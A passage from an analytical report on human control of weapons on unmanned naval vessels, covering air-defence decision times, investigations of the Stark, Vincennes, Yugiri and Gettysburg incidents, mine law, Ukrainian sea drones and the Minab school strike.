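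The mechanical half of this argument is more convincing than the half about commanders. Panter and Falcone offer no war game or experiment showing that captains would react this way, and a captain who loses her sensors might withdraw instead. They acknowledge that aircraft and satellites could replace some of the lost information, though other forces would want those too. The division between sensors and missiles has also become less clear. The medium vessels that the Navy ordered in 2026 carry their payload in containers, so losing one may also mean losing missiles.

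The Navy's 2026 sea trials included a long voyage, and its later order for 30 vessels suggests it was satisfied with the reliability it saw. But it requires the class to cover 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots, which takes only 100 hours. In the calculation above, a vessel that averages 1,000 hours between disabling failures would complete a 100-hour voyage 90% of the time but a two-month patrol only 24% of the time. In 2021 the Office of Naval Research asked industry for a generator that could run for more than 4,000 hours, or about five and a half months, without scheduled maintenance.

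Seahawk's deployment with the Theodore Roosevelt group could provide better evidence because it should last much longer than a trial. If the vessel spends months at sea with few repairs, Panter and Falcone's forecast of rapid mechanical decline will look too pessimistic. That result would be weaker evidence about vessels operating alone, since a carrier group can send technicians across. The deployment also would not test the risk of transmitting unless the vessel had to stay hidden. In peacetime, a crew ashore can ask for an engine report every few minutes, but in a war each reply could help an enemy target the vessel.

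## Air and missile defence

A sea-skimming missile can reach a ship within a minute or so of crossing its horizon, so air and missile defence is the best case for letting a machine fire by itself. Navies have had weapons that can do this for decades, and official inquiries have examined several of their worst failures in detail. An unmanned vessel with similar weapons would usually have a lower radar and so less warning, but it would have no crew to protect.

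### How much time a ship has

By the horizon formula given earlier, a radar 15 metres above the water can first detect a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 25 kilometres away. The missile covers that distance in 84 seconds at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, and in 30 seconds at 850 metres a second. A radar at 5 metres, a plausible height on a small unmanned vessel, can first detect the missile at about 18 kilometres, which leaves 61 seconds at the lower speed and 22 at the higher.

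A person has only part of this time to decide. Suppose the radar needs 5 seconds to establish a track, the ship's interceptor averages 900 metres a second, and the interceptor must hit the missile at least 3 kilometres from the ship. To leave time for a second shot, the ship must fire the first early enough to allow another 3 seconds for checking whether it missed.

| Radar height | Missile speed | Time to impact | Time to decide on a single shot | Time to decide with a second shot in reserve |
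|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 300 m/s | 84 s | 66 s | 57 s |
| 15 m | 850 m/s | 30 s | 18 s | 5 s |
| 5 m | 300 m/s | 61 s | 43 s | 35 s |
| 5 m | 850 m/s | 22 s | 10 s | None |

An officer with 66 seconds can check a track against the flight schedule and perhaps ask a colleague, but with 10 seconds she can do little more than agree with the software. For the low radar and the fast missile, even an instant decision leaves no time for a second shot.

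The officer also has to divide her attention when there are several attackers. Drones are slower, and one flying at 50 metres a second would take about six minutes to cover the same 18 kilometres. If eight arrive together, she has an average of 46 seconds for each. An executive at Chess Dynamics, a British maker of naval surveillance systems, described the problem to European Security & Defence as being overwhelmed and running out of time to deal with every target.

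Aircraft and other ships can give a crew more warning by reporting an attacker before it crosses the horizon. The crew then has to use the extra minutes, which the sailors on USS Stark failed to do.

### How Aegis and Phalanx divide the work

Militaries began automating air defence because attackers were too fast and too numerous to handle manually. The think tank CNAS (2021) traces this to the Japanese suicide attacks off Okinawa in 1945 and then to fear of atomic bombers. SAGE, the American system of the late 1950s, combined radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences were within range, but the operators gave the order to engage. According to CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue*, the US Navy developed Aegis because it needed to stop many anti-ship missiles attacking a group of ships almost simultaneously.

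The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes a system automated from detection to kill, with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. The crew makes much of its contribution before any target appears, through the packages of semiautomatic and automatic behaviour described earlier. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, calls these stored rules "doctrine".

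The Navy does not publish its actual rules, but a simple one might cover any contact that flies below 30 metres, moves faster than 250 metres a second, heads for the ship and gives no friendly reply. The work then proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Before the watch, officers decide which rules to load and which mode to use.
2. The radar detects a contact, and the software follows its speed, height and course.
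3. The software compares the track with the rules and pairs any match with a weapon.
4. In a semiautomatic mode, it waits for a person to approve the shot. In an automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it.

Approval can involve several people. According to the 1988 firing record of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes, one operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar, because the officer who had to authorize it had not completed his own steps. That officer pressed "engage" several times and each time received a prompt to select a weapon. The first missile left 17 seconds after someone turned the firing key at 06:54:05, following a third step at another console. That delay would have been too long in the case of the fast missile and the low radar.

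Phalanx is a gun with its own radar, meant to stop whatever gets past the other defences. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Investigators Focusing on Stark's Failure to Detect Missile* gives its 1980s rate of fire as 3,000 rounds a minute and its range as about one mile. A missile covers that mile in about five seconds at 300 metres a second and in two at 850, so nobody can usefully review a shot once the target is in range. The same newspaper's *Stark's Missile System May Have Been Malfunctioning* cites an official who said that in manual mode the gun should raise an alarm but would not fire. The main human decision about Phalanx is therefore whether to switch it to automatic beforehand.

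A captain who uses an automatic mode still decides where the ship goes, which contacts the rules cover and when to switch the mode off, and she may veto a shot if she has time. Turning on automatic fire because an attack seems likely is also a human decision made during the mission. If an unmanned vessel leaves port with automatic fire already on and never needs further permission, its defence is fully delegated, even if a supervisor ashore watches and could intervene.

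### USS Stark, 1987

On the evening of 17 May 1987, an Iraqi Mirage fighter fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The attack killed 37 sailors, and the ship did not fire a weapon during it. Rear Admiral Grant Sharp investigated, and the version of his report that the US Navy (2018) released shows how much warning the crew had.

Stark's captain learned of the fighter from an American radar plane about 50 minutes before the attack. The ship's own radar tracked it continuously from 21:01. The officer in charge of the combat information center, the room from which a warship's crew runs its sensors and weapons, assumed the fighter would pass harmlessly. At 21:03 a sailor asked to radio a warning, and the officer told him to wait. The fighter turned toward the ship at about 21:05, from 32.5 nautical miles away. Nobody in the room noticed the turn until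 21:07, about when the fighter launched its first missile.

The crew then had two minutes to prepare weapons that should have been ready. The Phalanx operator had gone to the toilet. The second-in-command, who had come in about something else, was sitting at the weapons console, and the officer who needed it had to ask him to get up. A lookout reported an incoming missile, but his warning never reached the officer in charge.

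Three accounts of the Phalanx setting differ, but in all of them the gun could not fire by itself. The captain, Glenn Brindel, said he had kept it in manual mode and had no time to switch it to automatic, according to the Los Angeles Times. Sharp found that it was on standby throughout the attack, not even in manual. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark report* describes the crew putting it on standby at about 21:08.

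An automatic setting would have removed the need for the absent operator, but it might not have protected the ship. A badly connected wire made Phalanx intermittently fail one of its tests, the crew had not fired it since March, and Stark never turned to clear its weapons' line of fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* reports that Sharp still concluded the combat system could have prevented the first hit if used properly.

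Sensing worked well enough to give the crew a chance, at least against the aircraft. Interpretation failed first, when the officer expected the fighter to pass, and then control of the weapons failed. Nearly all the errors were human. The rules of engagement were not the obstacle, since they stated that the Navy did not intend to absorb a first attack.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655, 1988

An American crew made the opposite mistake in the same waters the following year. On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus that had just taken off from Bandar Abbas, killing all 290 people aboard. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's computers. The American military was investigating its own conduct, but the tapes provide a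 check on the crew's memories of the sequence of events.

The tapes show that Aegis tracked the airliner correctly. The airliner was climbing through about 12,000 feet at 380 knots when the ship's captain, William Rogers, decided to fire. Several of his crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending toward them, and one remembered a speed of 445 knots.

The first mistake involved the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which triggers a coded radio reply from aircraft. An operator selected the airliner on his screen as it left Bandar Abbas, but he had to move the area from which his receiver accepted replies by hand, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The receiver probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, although the main system recorded only a type of code that any aircraft can send.

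The label then influenced how others read the evidence. One sailor kept reporting that the aircraft was descending, though his own display would have shown it climbing. The investigators, advised by Navy doctors, called this "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people distort new information to fit what they expect. A supervisor remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which the airliner reached only 33 seconds after the missiles hit it.

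The captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides correctly judged that the aircraft was not a threat, and two of his sailors recalled identifying it as an Iranian pilgrimage flight. On Vincennes, an officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. But Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats, and he had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. That is far longer than any time in the table above, and the human check was still inadequate.

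The lead investigator, Rear Admiral William Fogarty, concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. This is strong evidence that people can form a false picture from accurate sensor data. An automatic mode would not necessarily have spared the airliner, however, because the result would have depended on its firing rules. Standing orders required the crew to label aircraft coming from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy", and the airliner was approaching without answering warnings. An automatic mode set to fire on any such aircraft within 10 miles would also have shot it down, unless the rules required the aircraft to be descending.

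The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that one piece of information would have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack. Crowe also noted that nobody had advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft, which still required human judgment.

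The sensors therefore worked, but the crew misinterpreted the data, and the decision to fire followed from that mistake. People made the main errors, but the system's design made those errors easier to make. Aegis did not show altitude on the large screens that Rogers watched, and the IFF receiver did not automatically follow the selected aircraft.

Part of the time pressure came from deploying the ship there. The defense secretary approved the deployment over the objection of the chief of naval operations, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*. Crowe defended the decision because Aegis was the best protection against Iran's Silkworm missiles, but acknowledged that operating near an airfield could severely reduce Aegis's advantages.

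### The Japanese Phalanx, 1996

On 4 June 1996, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising with its Phalanx gun on a target towed by an American A-6 Intruder. The gun shot down the aircraft instead. Both aviators ejected and survived. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* reports that a mechanical failure was suspected at first, but investigators concluded that the cause was human error.

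*Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (The Virginian-Pilot, 1996) reports that the gunnery officer gave the order to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position. The Japanese investigation also faulted the captain for not noticing the mistake.

The length of the tow cable affected how hard the task was. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft, while a Japanese official said 100 metres. At 340 knots, the first figure would put the target roughly 25 seconds behind the aircraft, long enough for an officer to let the aircraft pass before firing. The second would put it about half a second behind, too short for a person to time an order safely.

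Phalanx's sensing worked in the narrow sense that it detected and tracked a real object. But the ship failed to distinguish the aircraft from the target, and the officer released the gun too early. The main error was the officer's, although a gun that could recognize an aircraft might have caught it. Later versions of Phalanx have infrared and daylight cameras aligned with the barrel, which can help a crew see what the gun is about to hit, though they would help less if the crew had only two seconds to look.

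### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg was in the Red Sea protecting the carrier Harry S. Truman from the Houthis, a Yemeni armed group that had been firing drones and missiles at ships. The cruiser fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. One missile destroyed the first aircraft after its crew of two ejected, and another passed within a plane-length or two of the second. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the ship also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

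This time the equipment was faulty as well. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes repeated failures of IFF, the system that should have recognized the jets, and of Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The sailors on watch did not know that IFF was not working. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead was having problems too.

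The crew thought every friendly aircraft had already landed. They first labelled the two jets "unknown" and then mistook them for anti-ship missiles. A jet returning to a carrier descends as it approaches the ship, as an attacking missile may, so the lack of a friendly reply mattered a great deal. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators criticized the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology, an example of the automation bias described earlier.

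The investigators nevertheless blamed the captain most. They found his decision wrong given all the information available to him, and "neither reasonable nor prudent". He had lost situational awareness, and his team did not help him regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) adds that the cruiser's crew did not challenge mistakes forcefully enough and that the ship had trained too little with the rest of the group. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

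Control failed after the first shot. A voice on the radio told the ship to stop shooting, but the strike group's watch officer did not order anyone to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. The ship launched the two missiles within about a minute of each other, so a prompt order might have prevented the second launch.

The Gettysburg incident is the clearest case of failure by both machine and people. The machine's identification functions failed, people misinterpreted the remaining information, and the captain made a bad decision. An automatic mode that relied on the same missing IFF replies could also have fired. A Navy officer said the IFF software problem affected other ships, and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident.

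### What human approval added

| Case | Sensing | Interpretation | Decision | Control | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark | Tracked the aircraft | Crew expected it to pass | No order to fire | Weapons not ready | People |
| Vincennes | Accurate | Climbing airliner taken for a descending fighter | Fired on a false picture | Missiles followed the order | People, helped by poor displays |
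| Yugiri | Tracked a real aircraft | Aircraft not separated from the target | Fired too early | Captain missed the error | People |
| Gettysburg | Identification and data links faulty | Jets taken for missiles | Fired against the available evidence | No prompt cease-fire | People and machine |

In each of the three mistaken shootings, a person ordered fire or decided to engage, so human involvement did not protect the aircraft. Human approval was most likely to help when it added information the weapon lacked, such as the warning on Vincennes that the contact might be a commercial aircraft.

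These cases cannot show how often people or machines make such mistakes, because investigators study disasters much more closely than successful defences. The destroyer USS Carney shot down 14 drones in one day in December 2023, and more than 30 American surface warships have taken part in the sustained fighting in the region. Calculating an error rate would require counts of correct shots and correct decisions to hold fire, as well as the rules and modes in use each time.

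The cases suggest different remedies for different failures. Automatic fire can compensate for an unattended console, as on Stark, if the weapon works and has a clear line of fire, but it cannot correct a misidentified contact. On Vincennes, a display showing the captain that the aircraft was climbing might have helped more. On Gettysburg, the crew most needed to know that the ship's identification equipment had failed.

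### When nobody is aboard

Gary Roughead, a retired admiral and former chief of naval operations, said in 2026 that immediate self-defence is the exception to human control over weapons. One strong reason for this view is that a fast missile leaves little time for a human decision. Another, on a crewed ship, is that waiting for certainty may kill sailors. Only the first reason applies to an unmanned vessel.

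A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that a contact is a missile and not an aircraft. Let S be the number of lives lost aboard the ship if it holds fire against a missile, and A the number lost if it shoots down an aircraft. If every weapon hits its target, firing reduces the expected number of deaths when

p > A / (A + S)

Suppose a missile hit would kill 37 people, the number killed on USS Stark. If a contact could be either a missile or a fighter with two people aboard, firing saves lives on average when the probability that it is a missile exceeds about 5%. If it could be an airliner with 290 aboard instead of a fighter, the threshold is 89%. An unmanned vessel has no one aboard to protect, so firing at something that might carry people can never reduce the expected loss of life aboard the vessel and the aircraft combined.

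Firing may not be justified on financial grounds either. The Navy's new medium vessels cost an average of $40 million, while Breaking Defense reports a value of $60 million for another Super Hornet lost on the Truman's deployment. With these figures, the same formula gives a threshold of 60%, without counting the lives of the aircrew. A vessel full of missiles would be worth more, which would lower the threshold, but a navy would still have to decide how much danger to aviators it would accept to save equipment.

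If the missile is heading for a carrier and the unmanned vessel is only launching the interceptor, thousands of lives are at stake and there is again a case for firing instantly. The software would have to identify which ship was in danger, which may be hard when a carrier and its escorts are close together. A rule based on the number of lives at risk would give more latitude to weapons that protect crewed ships, whereas the American exemption for local defence, read literally, gives them less.

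Measuring a contact's speed can help a vessel avoid firing on crewed aircraft. No crewed aircraft flies 5 metres above the sea at 850 metres a second, so a vessel that reliably measures both values can treat such a contact as a missile without recognizing its exact type. The fastest missiles, which leave the least time for a human decision, are therefore among the easiest contacts to classify. A slow drone may look more like a helicopter or a light aircraft, but a person has minutes to check it. Missiles at around 300 metres a second are harder to handle because a fighter can fly that fast and a vessel with its radar 5 metres above the water has only about a minute to respond.

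A navy could let the vessel fire automatically at very fast, very low contacts, but require it to ask a person before firing at anything else that might have someone aboard. While it waited for an answer, the vessel could launch decoys or jam a missile's radar, since jamming an airliner's radar by mistake is much less likely to kill anyone than firing a missile at it. These measures would not protect the vessel from every attack, and an enemy who learned the rules could choose a slower missile, but losing an empty ship may be preferable to shooting down a crewed aircraft by mistake.

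The Navy's large unmanned vessels could not fire automatically under the budget language that requires a remote operator to act. A Congressional Research Service report quoted by Osborn said that each vessel could carry 16 to 32 missile tubes. If the ship's radar were mounted low and the incoming missile were fast, the operator would have about 10 seconds to receive the warning, understand it and reply, so the ship would depend heavily on neighbouring ships for defence.

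Osborn describes intercepting incoming attacks as a "non-lethal" mission that machines might carry out alone. Such an interception is non-lethal when the target is a missile or a drone. But Gettysburg's crew mistakenly thought it was shooting at missiles, so intending a shot to be non-lethal does not guarantee that it will be.

An unmanned vessel sailing ahead of a carrier risks misidentifying friendly aircraft, which may pass it whenever they take off or land. If its identification friend or foe (IFF) receiver fails, they may all appear unfriendly, and no sailor is aboard to hear an engine or see a jet's lights. The vessel should therefore test its identification equipment continually and narrow its rules for automatic engagement as soon as a test fails. It also needs to receive cease-fire calls directly from pilots, since its supervisor may be watching another vessel or have lost the link.

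## Attack on ships and strike on land

A navy planning an attack on ships or a strike on land usually has hours or days, while a ship defending itself against a missile may have a minute, so people can make the necessary decisions before any weapon leaves port. A commander specifies the enemy, the area, the type of target and the time when the attack must end, and the weapon then searches within those limits. A machine can therefore carry out more of these two missions alone than of most others. The main danger is that the target or its surroundings have changed since a person last looked.

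### How far a ship can move before the weapon arrives

Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft finds an enemy ship, and a weapon sets off at once from a distance D. If the weapon travels at speed v and the ship at speed u, then by the time the weapon arrives the ship may be anywhere within a circle of radius

r = uD / v

The area of the circle grows with the square of the travel time. The table below assumes that the ship can make 20 knots and uses an invented traffic density of one neutral ship per 100 square nautical miles. A busy strait would have far more traffic.

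| Weapon | Distance (nautical miles) | Travel time | Area where the target may be (square nautical miles) | Neutral ships in that area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at 550 knots | 100 | 11 minutes | 42 | 0.4 |
| Missile at 480 knots | 250 | 31 minutes | 340 | 3 |
| Explosive boat at 35 knots | 100 | 2 hours 51 minutes | 10,300 | 103 |

The boat has about 250 times as much sea to search as a missile launched from the same place. With a radar on a 4-metre mast, it could detect a warship from about 16 nautical miles, so it would cover less than a tenth of its search area at any moment. A navy can avoid most of this search by updating the target's position while the boat is on its way, by having a person steer the boat, or by attacking a ship tied up at a pier.

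### Mines and the treaty of 1907

A sea mine stays where someone put it, without searching for targets, until a ship comes close enough to set it off. The oldest kind, the contact mine, explodes when a hull strikes it. Later kinds react to a ship's magnetism, its noise or the change in water pressure beneath it.

Mines from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 kept sinking merchant and fishing vessels after it ended. In 1907 governments meeting at The Hague agreed on a treaty that forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must do so if they miss. A state may not lay contact mines off an enemy's coast solely to stop merchant ships, though it can nearly always claim another purpose.

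These rules limit how long a weapon may stay dangerous once nobody controls it, but none of them requires a person to approve an explosion. They are a promising model for unmanned vessels because an inspector can test a timer much more easily than decision-making software.

The treaty's text covers only contact mines and torpedoes, and it is unclear whether an armed robotic vessel resembles either. In *When Robots Rule the Waves?* (2016), the philosopher Robert Sparrow and George Lucas, who taught ethics to American naval officers, raise the possibility that armed autonomous submarines, at least, are elaborate drifting mines and that states should prohibit them.

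Sparrow and Lucas also consider a counterexample, CAPTOR, a moored American device that listens for submarines and launches a torpedo at one without anyone approving the launch. Navies have used versions of it since 1979 with little international protest. But Sparrow and Lucas caution that CAPTOR stays in one place, that crews on the surface think it is no threat to them, and that it had not killed any civilians when they wrote. Opinion could change quickly if an autonomous weapon sank a passenger ship.

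An explosive boat is most like a mine when it breaks down, because a boat with a failed engine and a live warhead is a drifting mine. Sparrow and Lucas think autonomous weapons must be able to make themselves harmless on command or after a set period. The set period matters more, since a boat that has lost its power or its radio will not receive the command.

### Missiles that search for a ship

In the 1980s the US Navy had an anti-ship version of the Tomahawk missile. It could fly about 250 nautical miles, far beyond the view of the ship that launched it, and then follow a search pattern until its radar found something. During the flight of about half an hour, the target could move 10 miles, with several neutral ships in the same area, as the second row of the table shows. The missile's radar was poor at establishing whose ship it had found.

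The Navy withdrew the missile in the 1990s, partly because it might hit the wrong ship and partly because the collapse of the Soviet Union had removed the fleet it was built to fight. The missile could fly and explode as intended, but officers had no good way to update their decision during the half hour it was in flight.

Newer missiles reduce this problem. Many can receive an updated target position in flight, and some carry sensors that compare a ship with stored descriptions. Norway's Naval Strike Missile, for example, uses an infrared camera. In a 2013 test off California, a bomber launched an American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile. The missile stopped communicating with its operators about halfway through its flight, then picked one of three ships and hit it.

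The Pentagon called that missile semi-autonomous because people had selected the target beforehand. An officer may also select a "specific target group", such as an enemy carrier with four escorts, and send a missile that will seek only the carrier.

The ability to recognize a ship's class can help a missile avoid civilian ships as well as sink carriers. A simple missile that homes on the largest radar echo may hit a merchant tanker that has strayed near some destroyers, while one that recognizes the destroyers' class may fly past the tanker. But software that recognizes ships well in tests often does much worse on unfamiliar ones, and good test results may tempt a navy to let the missile search a larger area. A missile runs out of fuel within minutes or hours, which limits how long it can search. An unmanned vessel may be able to loiter for weeks, so a commander has to set a time limit.

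### Ukraine's boats

Ukraine has sunk Russian warships mainly with boats that people steer remotely. Operators ashore watch live video from the boat, usually over a satellite link, and the footage Ukraine releases often shows the target growing larger in the boat's camera. The operator chooses the ship, may choose which part of the hull to hit, and can turn the boat away if the ship proves to be the wrong one. This largely removes the problem of finding the target, as long as the link holds.

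The same family of boats has also shot down aircraft. On 31 December 2024, Ukraine shot down a Russian Mi-8 helicopter with a missile fired from a sea drone, according to Ukrinform's *Intel chief says Ukraine's naval drones down two, not one, Russian Su-30s*. On 2 May 2025, near the Russian port of Novorossiysk, a Magura boat shot down at least one Su-30 fighter with a modified Sidewinder, an American heat-seeking missile. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute, calls this the first time unmanned surface vessels intercepted crewed fighters.

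Kyrylo Budanov, then the head of Ukraine's military intelligence, later raised the number of fighters shot down to two. In The War Zone's *Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats*, he describes an attack with three Magura-7 boats, two of which fired. He said a civilian ship had rescued the first fighter's crew, and early reports indicated the second crew had died.

It is less clear who decided to fire at the aircraft than who decided to ram the ships. Ukrinform credits the downing of one Su-30 to a boat operated by Group 13, a military intelligence unit. Großwald's *Ukraine Magura V5 Drone Downs Russian Su-30 in First Sea-to-Air Kill* calls the boat remotely operated, but it names a different model from the one Budanov named, so its details deserve some caution. Neither source describes the moment of firing.

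A person probably released the missiles, given how Ukraine runs its other boats. The missiles then steered themselves toward the aircraft's heat, much as they do when a fighter pilot fires them. If so, a human was in the loop for the shot but not for the last few seconds of flight. This is an inference, and software could have released a missile once its seeker found a strong enough heat source.

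### Three American boats at Bandar Abbas

On 12 July 2026, three Corsair sea drones exploded at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base. CENTCOM, the US military command for the Middle East, described the target as a submarine and ship maintenance facility and called the strike the first American use of sea drones in combat (*U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran*, 2026). The Aviationist (2026) reports that the boats got deep inside the base and that the onboard video shows a small Ghadir-class submarine on a maintenance stand. The footage ends with the explosions, so it does not show how much damage they did.

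People almost certainly chose the target before the boats set off. The attack was part of a wave of strikes on dozens of Iranian military targets, and a dock does not move, so the boats only had to reach a known location.

CENTCOM has not said who steered the boats, whether anyone had to approve the last part of the run, or whether anyone could have stopped it. New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* reports, citing CENTCOM, that the boats approached under autonomous control, but CENTCOM's published statement does not include this claim. New Atlas also credits the attack to the Navy's Task Force 59, whereas The Aviationist reports that a defence official told USNI News that CENTCOM had run it directly.

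The Corsair can navigate without radio or satellite positioning and coordinate an attack with other boats, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *U.S. Navy Corsairs Just Conducted Its First Kamikaze Drone Boat Attack*. The three boats could therefore have steered themselves to the target, but a person could equally have steered them.

Breaking Defense's *In first, US uses sea drones in combat in Iran strikes* (2026) describes footage that appears to have been filmed from the bow of one boat during its final approach. The explosion would have destroyed any recorder on board, so the boat almost certainly transmitted the footage before it exploded. At least one outgoing link therefore worked inside an enemy naval base, and someone could have watched the approach live. An aircraft overhead was also filming. This evidence does not show that anyone watching could send an order back to the boat.

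American policy treats the boats in much the same way whether a person or software steered them. If an operator selected the dock as the target, the boats were semi-autonomous weapons, even if software did all the steering. But if people were working on the dock, an operator steering a boat might have seen them in the last seconds and turned it aside.

A human operator does not guarantee control. Inside Unmanned Systems disputes CENTCOM's claim to a first by citing the "Apex" boats of August 1944, landing craft that each carried four tons of TNT. The US Navy assembled 54 of them, with 27 control vessels to steer them by radio, to clear underwater obstacles off southern France. Some worked well, but one caused heavy casualties aboard an American submarine chaser, and off another beach most malfunctioned. Allied warships had to destroy several that were veering toward friendly ships.

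### How a strike on land reaches the launcher

A planned strike on a building gives people even more time than an attack on a ship. American doctrine has long divided such "deliberate" targeting into six phases. The April 2026 revision added a chapter on AI, but the older cycle is still a good guide to where decisions are made.

| Phase | What people do | What an unmanned vessel does |
|---|---|---|
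| Objectives | A commander decides what the attack should achieve | Nothing |
| Target development | Analysts establish what a site is and why it matters, and others review their work | May supply some of the evidence |
| Capabilities analysis | Planners compare weapons and estimate harm to civilians | Reports which missiles it has |
| Decision and assignment | A commander approves the target and assigns a unit | Receives its task |
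| Planning and execution | Staff plan the missile's flight, check that the target is still valid and order the launch | Sails to its position and launches |
| Assessment | Analysts judge the damage | May relay pictures |

A target that may soon disappear, such as a missile launcher on a truck, goes through a shortened version of these steps. For a fixed site, the vessel is mainly a launcher. It has to be in the right place with a working missile, but it does not have to classify the building 500 miles away as a radar station or a hospital.

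USV Ranger also served as a launcher in its 2021 missile test, firing from a shipping container on its deck. Replacing a destroyer with such a vessel removes the launch crew from the fifth phase, but the rest of the process can stay the same. A launch crew usually works from coordinates that others supply, so removing it may only slightly reduce human judgment about the target.

The mission is fully delegated if the vessel sails with orders to launch at 4 a.m. and nobody has to confirm them. It is not fully delegated if the vessel must wait in position for permission to launch, as the Navy's budget language would require of its large unmanned vessels. That final decision is useful if the operator receives new information after the vessel sails, but otherwise she can only confirm what other people decided earlier.

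### What people approved at Minab

On 28 February 2026, two Tomahawk missiles struck a school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The most detailed public account is *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times that draws on unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation. The officials describe a series of smaller failures, none of which caused the disaster by itself.

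The earliest failure was in target development. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that the school had its own entrances and walls separating it from the base, apparently by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database.

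Later steps gave people further chances to catch the mistake. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time to check each one. Planners used Maven, a Palantir system that combines more than 150 data sources for commanders. Work on target lists that had once taken staff hours took minutes. Some personnel expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why.

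Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also made cuts of about 90% to the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths. CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and none of the remaining specialists reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not required, and it is unclear whether one would have caught the error.

The officials list overreliance on AI among the causes, but they do not describe software mistaking a school for a base. The wrong classification was already in the database when planners fed it into Maven. Palantir denies responsibility for the data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, though as a contractor with much to lose, it has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, the evidence made public so far fits a simpler explanation, that people made the error earlier and it went uncorrected in a hurried process that used fast software.

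Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the school strike in Iran exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But the missiles hit the place that people had sent them to, so their own autonomy does not appear to have been the problem. An unmanned vessel could have launched them with the same result.

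A UN fact-finding mission judged the American failure to verify the target more harshly than the officials did, saying it "went beyond negligence". It found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to delay the Pentagon's own report until after the elections, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way.

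American targeting has traditionally involved analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews, so many people may have a chance to stop an attack on a mistaken target. Human approval guarantees that someone had the authority to refuse, but that person may have had no reason to do so.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on where the reviewers get their information. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and five reviewers examine each one. If each reviewer looks at separate evidence and catches half the errors, the number of wrong targets that survive is

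10 × 0.5^5 ≈ 0.3

But if all five people read the same outdated database entry, and nothing in it looks odd, they will catch none of the ten. A sixth person reading that entry would not help, but one person with a recent photograph would catch about five.

Such a check need not take long. At 20 minutes per target, 14 analysts could look at recent pictures of 1,000 sites in about three eight-hour days, or 333 hours of work in total. Difficult sites would take longer, and some would need more than a picture, but a school that had operated openly for years should not have been among the hardest to check.

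Software can also help. After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some. A simpler safeguard would be a rule that blocks a launch if nobody has confirmed the target's use within, say, the past 30 days. An unmanned vessel could apply that rule without being able to recognize a school.

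### Neutral ships, surrender and targets that change

The Minab site had changed years before anyone launched a missile, so for any attack the time that matters runs from the last proper check of the target, which may be long before the launch. If a missile arrives 11 minutes after a clear identification, the situation has little time to change. A boat that spends a week looking for enemy ships may meet several situations that its commander did not foresee.

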